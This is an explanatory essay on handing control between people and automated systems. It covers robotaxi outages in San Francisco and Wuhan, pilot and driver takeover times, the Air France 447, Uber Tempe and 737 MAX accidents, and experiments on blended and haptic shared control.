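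According to SFCTA, Waymo cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits with Waymo keeping its service running for almost an hour after the requests surged.

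### Wuhan

A robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan took far longer to fix. On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 PM, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. One passenger sat for nearly two hours on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, and he could not reach anyone using the car's emergency button.

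Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, while Carscoops (2026) reports about 200 cars and several collisions. Nobody was injured.

Police called the stoppage a system failure, and there are two unofficial accounts of what failed. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who blamed a command from Baidu's engineers telling the cars to stop and collect data. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' fallback, stopping where they were. Both accounts are plausible, and in both a single central system could stop every car.

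Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day, and China froze new robotaxi licences in April. Regulators finished a safety review of the industry in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that passengers could book again from early August, but only in outlying districts, and that Baidu had still not published the cause by September. A fault lasting one evening had stopped the service for about four months. Even if nothing else went wrong, availability for 2026 would be about two-thirds. Restoring a machine to service includes persuading regulators that it is safe, which can take much longer than the repair.

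### Covering for people and covering for fleets

Human downtime is usually staggered because people fall ill at different times and managers schedule their rest. Suppose a transport company needs 100 drivers a day, and each is absent 3 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it employs 110, it will be short of drivers on only about one day in 2,000. If it replaced them with 110 cars that were also unavailable 3 percent of the time, but always together, it would have no cars on 11 days a year, and the ten spares wouldn't help. To keep running on those days, it would need 100 people on standby or another fleet that doesn't share the fault.

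People are also sometimes impaired or absent at the same time. Nearly everyone is sleepiest in the hours before dawn, and during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, airlines cancelled thousands of flights because so many crew members were ill at once. But a virus takes days or weeks to spread through a workforce, while a software command can reach a fleet in seconds.

While robotaxis carry a small share of a city's passengers, human-driven taxis and buses can take those passengers during an outage. This gets harder as the fleet grows and human drivers leave the trade. Keeping drivers in reserve is expensive, and people who seldom drive lose the skill.

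Companies rely on a small number of remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when requests arrive independently, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each needs confirmation after every five minutes of driving, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. Together, 70 assistants can give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes. It drives for five minutes and blocks a junction for the other 6.4. With 140 assistants, each stop would last little more than the minute the answer takes. If the cars instead needed confirmation only every ten minutes, the original 70 assistants could keep each stop to about a minute and a half.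 Apart from the 70, these figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply real ones. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven American companies it asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

Waymo has mainly worked on its cars' requests for confirmation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and need fewer confirmations, and an alert warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. Bilal Mahmood, the San Francisco supervisor who called the hearing, also wants Waymo to be able to add staff quickly in emergencies. Both measures are sensible, since marking blackouts won't help if something else, such as a flood or an earthquake, causes the next surge.

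Adding remote assistants can't help a car that has lost its connection. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over in that case, which assumes that the car can find a safe place without advice. A mandatory Chinese standard, whose final draft was ready in June 2026, would require cars to handle a failed link or failed remote help on their own, according to 凤凰网. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the San Francisco jams show why the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Under the current definition, a car stopped in the middle of a junction might qualify.

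Airline pilots use simulators to practise for a colleague collapsing, and robotaxi companies could similarly practise for the loss of remote help. A company could disconnect a few dozen empty cars from their remote assistants late at night, with staff nearby, and time how long the cars take to clear the road. The assistants need practice too, because a surge in requests leaves them seconds to judge each junction, and one wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus.

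## Handing control from one to the other

When one side of a system fails, the other has to take control before harm occurs. A simple subtraction shows whether it can:

margin = time until harm − time to notice the failure − time to regain effective control

Suppose a car's software loses track of the lane on a bend, and the car will leave the road in 4 seconds. A driver who needs 2 seconds to steer properly after noticing the problem will have 1 second to spare if they notice it after 1 second, but will be half a second too late if they notice it after 2.5 seconds. The same calculation applies when a machine takes over to correct a person's error. The machine can usually act faster, but it may detect the danger late or react to one that doesn't exist.

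### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation slows both of the human's steps. A person watching a machine that nearly always works is slow to notice when it fails. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault is too big to correct, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

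Regaining control is slower because skills fade. An experienced plant operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge wrote that after years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again, and has to take over just when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator responding to an alarm can't do that.

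Later evidence supports Bainbridge more strongly on the loss of cognitive skills than on the loss of manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out which step came next and recognising failed instruments. Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

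### How many seconds drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a takeover request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, while one group that averaged 0.87 seconds only had to brake for a bright red stop sign.

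Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
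| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. They do much better on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that a driver's first real emergency will go worse than the laboratory average.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and calculated a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting to intervene, so the figure may be a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

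Average takeover times also don't show which drivers are most at risk. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from the slowest takeovers. Suppose that takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About a third of drivers would need more than 3 seconds, 7.5 percent more than 5, and 1.8 percent more than 7. If a fleet asked for 10,000 takeovers a day and allowed 7 seconds for each, about 180 a day would come too late.

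Drivers may not have effective control when they first touch the wheel, either. In the driving-simulator study *Under pressure*, people steered less steadily after taking over from a failed system, whether or not the car had announced the failure. All but one of those who took over still controlled their speed and distance safely.

Some cars give far less time to take over than any of these drivers needed. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping couldn't handle. One alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Only a driver who was already watching and had seen the problem coming could have used such a warning.

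### Does more automation make rescue harder?

If Bainbridge was right, people should do worse in a failure when the machine had been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in a later paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. When the degree of automation (DOA) was higher, meaning the machine did more of the job or decided more of it alone, people performed better and had less to do as long as the machine worked. When it failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

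Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested part of this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but they resolved about as many. That delay matters only when there is little time to spare. The experiment may understate the effect of more automation, because a system that fails on one conflict in five would keep people more alert than one that fails once a year.

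Most of these experiments used simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes a test of more complex work, in which licensed nuclear crews followed realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator with different degrees of automated help. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and knew more about the state of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

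In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed, while the automated help kept working. It isn't surprising that help with procedures didn't hurt people who were dealing with a stuck valve. The objection seems decisive in showing that the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, and that its test of awareness asked which plant readings mattered rather than what they currently were. Operators' ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation.

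The reply doesn't show that the effect exists in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues call an open question. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that the highest level of automation in a complex control task gave the most consistent performance and the lowest workload, even during disruptions. But a disruption that the automation can manage is different from a failure of the automation itself. There is good evidence that more automation slows people's recovery from automation failures in simple tasks, but still too little to say how much it slows professionals.

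### Flight 447, step by step

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the human's job into detecting the error, understanding it and correcting it. On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the crew didn't detect that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. On Air France Flight 447, the crew detected the failure at once but didn't understand it.

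According to the 2012 final report by BEA, the French accident investigators, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and about a second later the co-pilot in the right-hand seat said he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to hold a set pitch and thrust, which in steady cruise means changing little.

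An Airbus's flight computers normally prevent the pilots from stalling the plane, however hard they pull back on the stick. The computers need consistent airspeed readings to do this. When ice made the readings disagree, the computers switched to a mode without stall protection, and the autopilot disconnected at the same time.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The co-pilot takes manual control |
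| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The airspeed readings have recovered; the plane is near its highest point |
| 1 minute 38 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, although the plane is still stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea, killing all 228 people aboard |

The stall warning stopped because the plane's nose was so high relative to the airflow that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and below that speed the computers treated the stall sensors' readings as invalid. When the co-pilot later, correctly, lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Pilots who were already confused could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

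The crew had plenty of time compared with a driver, but they used it up trying to understand the aircraft's behaviour. BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. This is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, although confusing displays and poor cooperation in the cockpit also contributed.

### Tempe, step by step

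On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
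| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It identifies a bicycle directly ahead and an emergency, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow gently, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

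The car was doing about 44 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second per second, it would have needed 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The software therefore had about 4 seconds after first detecting her to start braking. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly too late to avoid her by braking alone, but full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

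The operator was supposed to be the fallback. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, but a surprised driver needs around 1.5 seconds to start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one some months earlier and rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the results suggested that its system would have prevented the impact in 17.

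### Trusting the machine too much

The NTSB called the operator's inattention "automation complacency". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and they can't overcome it with simple practice.

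A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads people to fail to act when the aid gives no prompt, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flying task a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. These participants responded to 59 percent of the events the aid missed, although the instruments showed them correctly. Participants without the aid responded to 97 percent of those events.

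*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at three cases and concluded that keeping a human in the loop can't prevent all accidents. Organisations can reduce automation bias with training and clear policies, but accidents can still happen, especially under stress. The Tempe operator's behaviour fits automation bias, though her employer had done little to prevent it.

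### Rescues that succeed

Judging by Jon Holbrook's figures for routine airline flights, most successful rescues never reach an accident report. BEA examined about a dozen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The crews kept control, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude generally stayed within about 1,000 feet. Several didn't recognise the problem or follow the procedure exactly. Pilots therefore usually survived the kind of failure that occurred on Flight 447, even when they didn't fully understand it.

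Crews can also cope with failures that nobody has trained them for. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's other systems. The five pilots in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through a long series of computer messages, checked whether the plane could still land, and brought all 469 people back safely. They had time and three more pilots than the usual crew of two, but a driver whose car is about to hit something has no time and no extra help.

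### When the machine takes over

Automatic emergency braking relies on a machine reacting faster than a person. The system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second can prevent the impact if they start 0.7 seconds before it. A surprised driver would have to see the danger 2.2 seconds before. Between those two points, the system can still prevent the crash but the driver can't. It can therefore wait before braking, so it will seldom interfere with a driver who has the situation under control.

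Automatic braking works well for the crashes it was first designed to prevent. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA that pools crash data reported that it cut crashes in which a car hits the one in front by 49 percent. The reduction was 46 percent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for those from 2021 to 2023. The version for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by only 9 percent. IIHS estimated a 27 percent reduction for pedestrians alone, but it found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting, where drivers most need the help.

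Aircraft have several kinds of automatic rescue. Airbus computers limit how steeply pilots can bank or pitch, while a Boeing 777 resists extreme commands but lets pilots override it by pushing harder. When a system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters predicts that the plane is about to hit the ground, it rolls the plane upright and pulls it up. Its designers made it wait until the last moment because pilots who fly low on purpose would have switched off anything that interfered. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

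### An unneeded rescue on the 737 MAX

All these systems can also act on a danger that isn't there. The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX made it easier to pull the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down if it rose too far in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor on the side of the nose to measure the angle of the airflow. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down on a plane that was flying normally. It did so for up to about 9 seconds at a time, and if the pilots countered it with the trim switches, it started again 5 seconds after they let go.

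On October 29, 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air plane leaving Jakarta was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the MCAS software more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The plane dived into the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

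Boeing's safety case depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about 4 seconds. According to a US House committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had also left out the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause. In both accidents, the same fault made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and made the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

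The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut off the electric trim and completed the flight. Their recovery depended on who was aboard. Boeing's revised software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

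### Deciding when to take over

MCAS intervened when it should not have. A machine that requires more evidence before acting will make fewer unnecessary interventions, but it may act too late. In *Diffusion-SAFE*, Fan and Kennedy (2025) built a system that takes over from a human driver and recorded how it failed.

Their software predicts 15 paths the driver might take over the next 3 seconds and checks each against a map of the track. If more than half of the paths end off the track or in an obstacle, a second program, the copilot, starts to take over. The copilot plans 1.5 seconds ahead and gains authority in steps, beginning with a plan close to the driver's and ending with its own.

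The car stayed on the track and clear of obstacles in 93 percent of handovers in a simple driving game, and in 87 percent with a small physical race car. Switching instantly to the copilot worked 89 percent of the time in the game, but the control changes were 6.5 times as jerky. Averaging the driver's and the copilot's commands worked only 76 percent of the time.

Late triggering caused most of the failures in the game. On sharp bends, the predicted risk passed one half only after 1.5 seconds of steering could no longer save the car. On the race car, delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in measuring its position made this worse. With the threshold at one half, the driver stays in control even if 6 of the 15 guesses end in a crash. A lower threshold would start some rescues sooner, but it would also take control from drivers who would have made the bend. Fan and Kennedy found similar results for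 thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change would probably not be enough.

The success rates count only the handovers that the software started, so they leave out any crash it failed to predict. The system also had a complete map and, for the race car, 13 cameras tracking the car's position. A road car would have to detect danger with less information, so it would probably trigger handovers too late more often.

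### Reliance after a visible failure

People learn how far to trust a machine partly by watching it fail. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

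| What the robot did | Change in score after the video |
|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Lapse: moved to the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Mistake: put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Mistake: put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

Violette and colleagues preregistered their tests. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between failure types just missed their significance threshold (p = 0.068, against 0.05), so the ranking is only suggestive. If it holds, people are more cautious after the wrong kind of failure. A failed grip may not happen again, but software that confuses a flask with a bottle will probably do so again. In the flask video, 42 percent of viewers thought the robot had succeeded.

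Trust also came back quickly. After two further videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 percent of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence, although those who had seen only a failure in the first video were somewhat less confident than the others. Two successes are weak evidence, because a robot that failed three times in ten would succeed twice in a row about half the time. The participants watched videos online and couldn't stop the robot, so someone working beside one might be more careful.

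Griffiths and colleagues have found mixed evidence on how trust affects people's responses to automation failures. In an earlier experiment, people whose trust in the automation had risen were slower to step in when it failed. In the 2025 study, people were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their trust was higher than usual for them. The researchers suggest that rising trust may sometimes mean that a person has learned to predict the machine's errors. If so, designers should help people learn where the machine fails rather than try to raise or lower their trust.

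### Ways to gain time

When a car can predict that it will reach its limits, it can give the driver more time by warning earlier. It can announce the end of a mapped motorway a minute ahead, but it can't warn that it is about to misread a trailer, because it can't predict that mistake. Liang and colleagues also found that longer time budgets help only up to a point. If a request comes long before any visible reason for it, drivers may take it for a false alarm or lose concentration. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that someone holding a phone gets more time than someone watching the road. This is sensible, but the prediction has to cover the slowest drivers, whose response times are the hardest to predict.

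Driver monitoring shortens the time a driver takes to notice a problem. A camera could have detected that the Tempe operator was looking down and sounded an alert, or stopped the car, long before Herzberg stepped into the road. But drivers learn to satisfy such systems. In a 2024 IIHS study, volunteers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned to respond to the first reminder before the warnings escalated. They may have been paying more attention, or they may only have learned how little the system required. Monitoring also doesn't help people who are paying attention but have misunderstood the situation, like the crew of Flight 447.

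Practice shortens the time to regain control. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible, and she thought the most reliable automated systems might need the most training. The training should include surprises. In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had practised. The pilots did well when the emergencies came as they had in training, and less well when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Airlines can require simulator sessions every few months, but nobody requires drivers to practise taking over, so training is a much more practical remedy for professionals than for car owners.

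Limiting where and how fast automation may operate works without requiring any skill from the human. If a car can see a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead, it has 8.4 seconds before reaching it at 40 mph and 4.8 seconds at 70 mph. With the lognormal curve used above, about 0.7 percent of drivers would take longer than 8.4 seconds to respond and 8.7 percent longer than 4.8, before allowing for the time the car needs to brake. The limit makes the car less useful to its owner, which is why manufacturers tend to prefer the other remedies. Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds was stricter. It required a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and ruled out building the system if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable.

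## Controlling together

Every handover takes time, because whoever takes over has to notice the problem and regain control. Shared control removes the handover by having the person and the machine work on the same task throughout. The designer then has to decide how to combine their commands into one movement, and whose command prevails when they conflict.

### Averaging two commands

The simplest method is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

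command = *w* × person's command + (1 − *w*) × machine's command

The person's authority weight, *w*, is a number from 0 to 1. At 0.7, the person contributes 70 percent of the command. Traded control is the special case in which *w* is always 0 or 1 (*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, 2019). Engineers have used blending in powered wheelchairs, robot arms and cars, and *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used methods.

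The average of two sensible commands can be dangerous. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is heading for the middle of a crate 2 metres wide. To get past, the car's centre must be at least 1.9 metres to the left or right of the crate's centre. The driver steers to pass 2.5 metres to the left, which is safe. The software either fails to detect the crate and steers straight on, or detects it and steers to pass 2.5 metres to the right. In either case, averaging the two paths would steer the car into the crate.

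| Driver's weight | Software misses the crate | Software swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 m left, clear | 2.5 m left, clear |
| 0.9 | 2.25 m left, clear | 2 m left, clear |
| 0.75 | 1.88 m left, hit | 1.25 m left, hit |
| 0.5 | 1.25 m left, hit | Dead centre, hit |
| 0.1 | 0.25 m left, hit | 2 m right, clear |
| 0 | Dead centre, hit | 2.5 m right, clear |

When the software fails to detect the crate, the driver needs a weight of at least 0.76 to get past it. When the software swerves right, which is just as safe as the driver's choice, every weight between 0.12 and 0.88 causes a crash. A real driver would see that the car isn't turning enough and steer harder, but that takes time.

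In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) points out that a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found the same problem by searching for failures in simulation. Blending the person's commands with the robot's caused collisions even when the simulated person's commands were nearly perfect, because the two were sometimes heading for opposite sides of an obstacle.

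Trautman traces the problem to software that picks one best plan before taking the operator's command into account. He proposes that it keep all its good plans, each with a probability, and choose the path with the best combined score for safety, efficiency and closeness to the operator's command. In the crate example, the software would keep both the left and right swerves, and the driver's command would decide between them. This should work when the software has detected the crate. If it hasn't, it has no reason to plan a swerve, and the driver again needs most of the weight.

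### Setting the weight

A designer could give the machine less weight when it is more likely to fail. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, tried this with a robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft assembly. The machine's weight was 1 − *P*, where *P* was its probability of failure. The software had the hole's expected position and knew that the real one would typically be off by about 10 millimetres. It calculated the weight from the distance *d* between the peg and the surface where it expected the hole:

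machine's weight = Φ(*d* ÷ 10 mm)

Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The machine's weight was 0.98 at 20 millimetres from the surface, 0.84 at 10 millimetres and 0.5 at the surface itself. The machine therefore did most of the approach, and the operator, using a camera, took a larger part in the final adjustment. The operator's handle pulled towards the machine's planned path, and the pull weakened as the machine's weight fell, so the operator could feel when to rely on the machine less.

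Working alone, the arm failed more than half the time once the hole was more than 6 millimetres out of place. With a person sharing control, it succeeded at every offset up to 30 millimetres, but took 28 percent longer on average. One experienced user did all 70 shared runs, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well most people would do with it. The software also estimated its own uncertainty accurately. A machine that underestimates its chance of failing would keep authority it should give up, and silent failures cause the most trouble on the road.

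The paper also proposes a formula for the weight of a machine that can fail in several independent ways, which is 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities. This looks like a mistake. If a machine has two ways of failing, each with a probability of 10 percent, the formula gives it a weight of 0.99, up from 0.9 with only one. If either failure would spoil the task, the weight should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

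### Two forces on one wheel

In haptic shared control, the person physically adjusts how much control the machine has. In a car, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver grips harder and tenses the arms to override the motor, or relaxes to let it steer. Basic versions are already sold as lane-keeping assistance that works while the driver's hands are on the wheel.

A simple model treats the driver's arms and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own preferred angle. If the arms have stiffness *s* and the motor has stiffness *m*, the wheel settles at

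angle = (*s* × driver's angle + *m* × motor's angle) ÷ (*s* + *m*)

This is the blending formula again, with *w* equal to *s* ÷ (*s* + *m*). Suppose the driver is steering for 20 degrees and the motor for zero. If they are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 10 degrees. If the driver tenses up until the arms are four times as stiff as the motor, the wheel moves to 16 degrees. If the driver relaxes to a quarter of the motor's stiffness, it drops to 4. The driver can also feel the motor pulling the other way, and so notices the disagreement before the car has moved far, but cannot tell the reason for it from the force.

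*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) counts control as shared only if the person and the machine could each do the task alone under the right conditions. A warning light does not qualify, because the person still does all the steering. Neither do the computers that stabilise some fighter aircraft, because no pilot could fly those aircraft without them.

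### Eleven drivers and hidden obstacles

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested whether a driver and an automatic system can each compensate when the other fails to detect an obstacle. Eleven people, ten of them men, steered a simulated military vehicle along an 850-metre track at a fixed 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline, each appearing 40 metres ahead, which left about 4 seconds to avoid it. The researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation, so at least one of them could always detect the obstacle. The drivers knew that some obstacles would be hidden, but not which ones.

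The experiment had five conditions. In manual control the person drove alone, and in automatic control the software did. In active safety the person drove, and the software took the wheel when it predicted a collision. In autopilot the software drove until the person pressed a button on the wheel. In haptic shared control the person and the software both acted on the wheel all the time, and the researchers made the motor weak enough for the person to overpower. By the strict definition, active safety and autopilot are forms of traded control.

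| Condition | Obstacles hit, visible to both | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | Not applicable | 66 of 330 (20%) |
| Automatic | 0 of 24 | Not applicable | 6 of 6 | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
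| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

(The manual figure of 0 of 264 includes obstacles hidden from the automation, which played no part in those runs.)

Driving alone, the human and the automation each hit every obstacle they couldn't detect, and any form of cooperation prevented most of those collisions. Active safety was the least effective form because drivers often held on to the wheel when the motor turned it to avoid something they couldn't see. In the autopilot condition, drivers were slow to press the button when the automation missed an obstacle. They hit only one of these obstacles, but they swerved late and wide.

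Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but the evidence that it beats autopilot is weak, because the difference between six hits and ten could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference in hits among the three cooperative conditions was that active safety did worse on obstacles hidden from the driver. When avoiding obstacles, drivers strayed an average of 2.48 metres from the centreline with haptic control and 2.63 metres with autopilot, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

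More surprisingly, the cooperative teams hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both driver and machine could detect, while drivers alone hit none of 264. At the teams' rate of 1.5 percent, drivers alone would have had only about a 2 percent chance of hitting none, so cooperation probably caused some of these collisions. Haptic control had only one hit, which is too few to attribute to sharing control.

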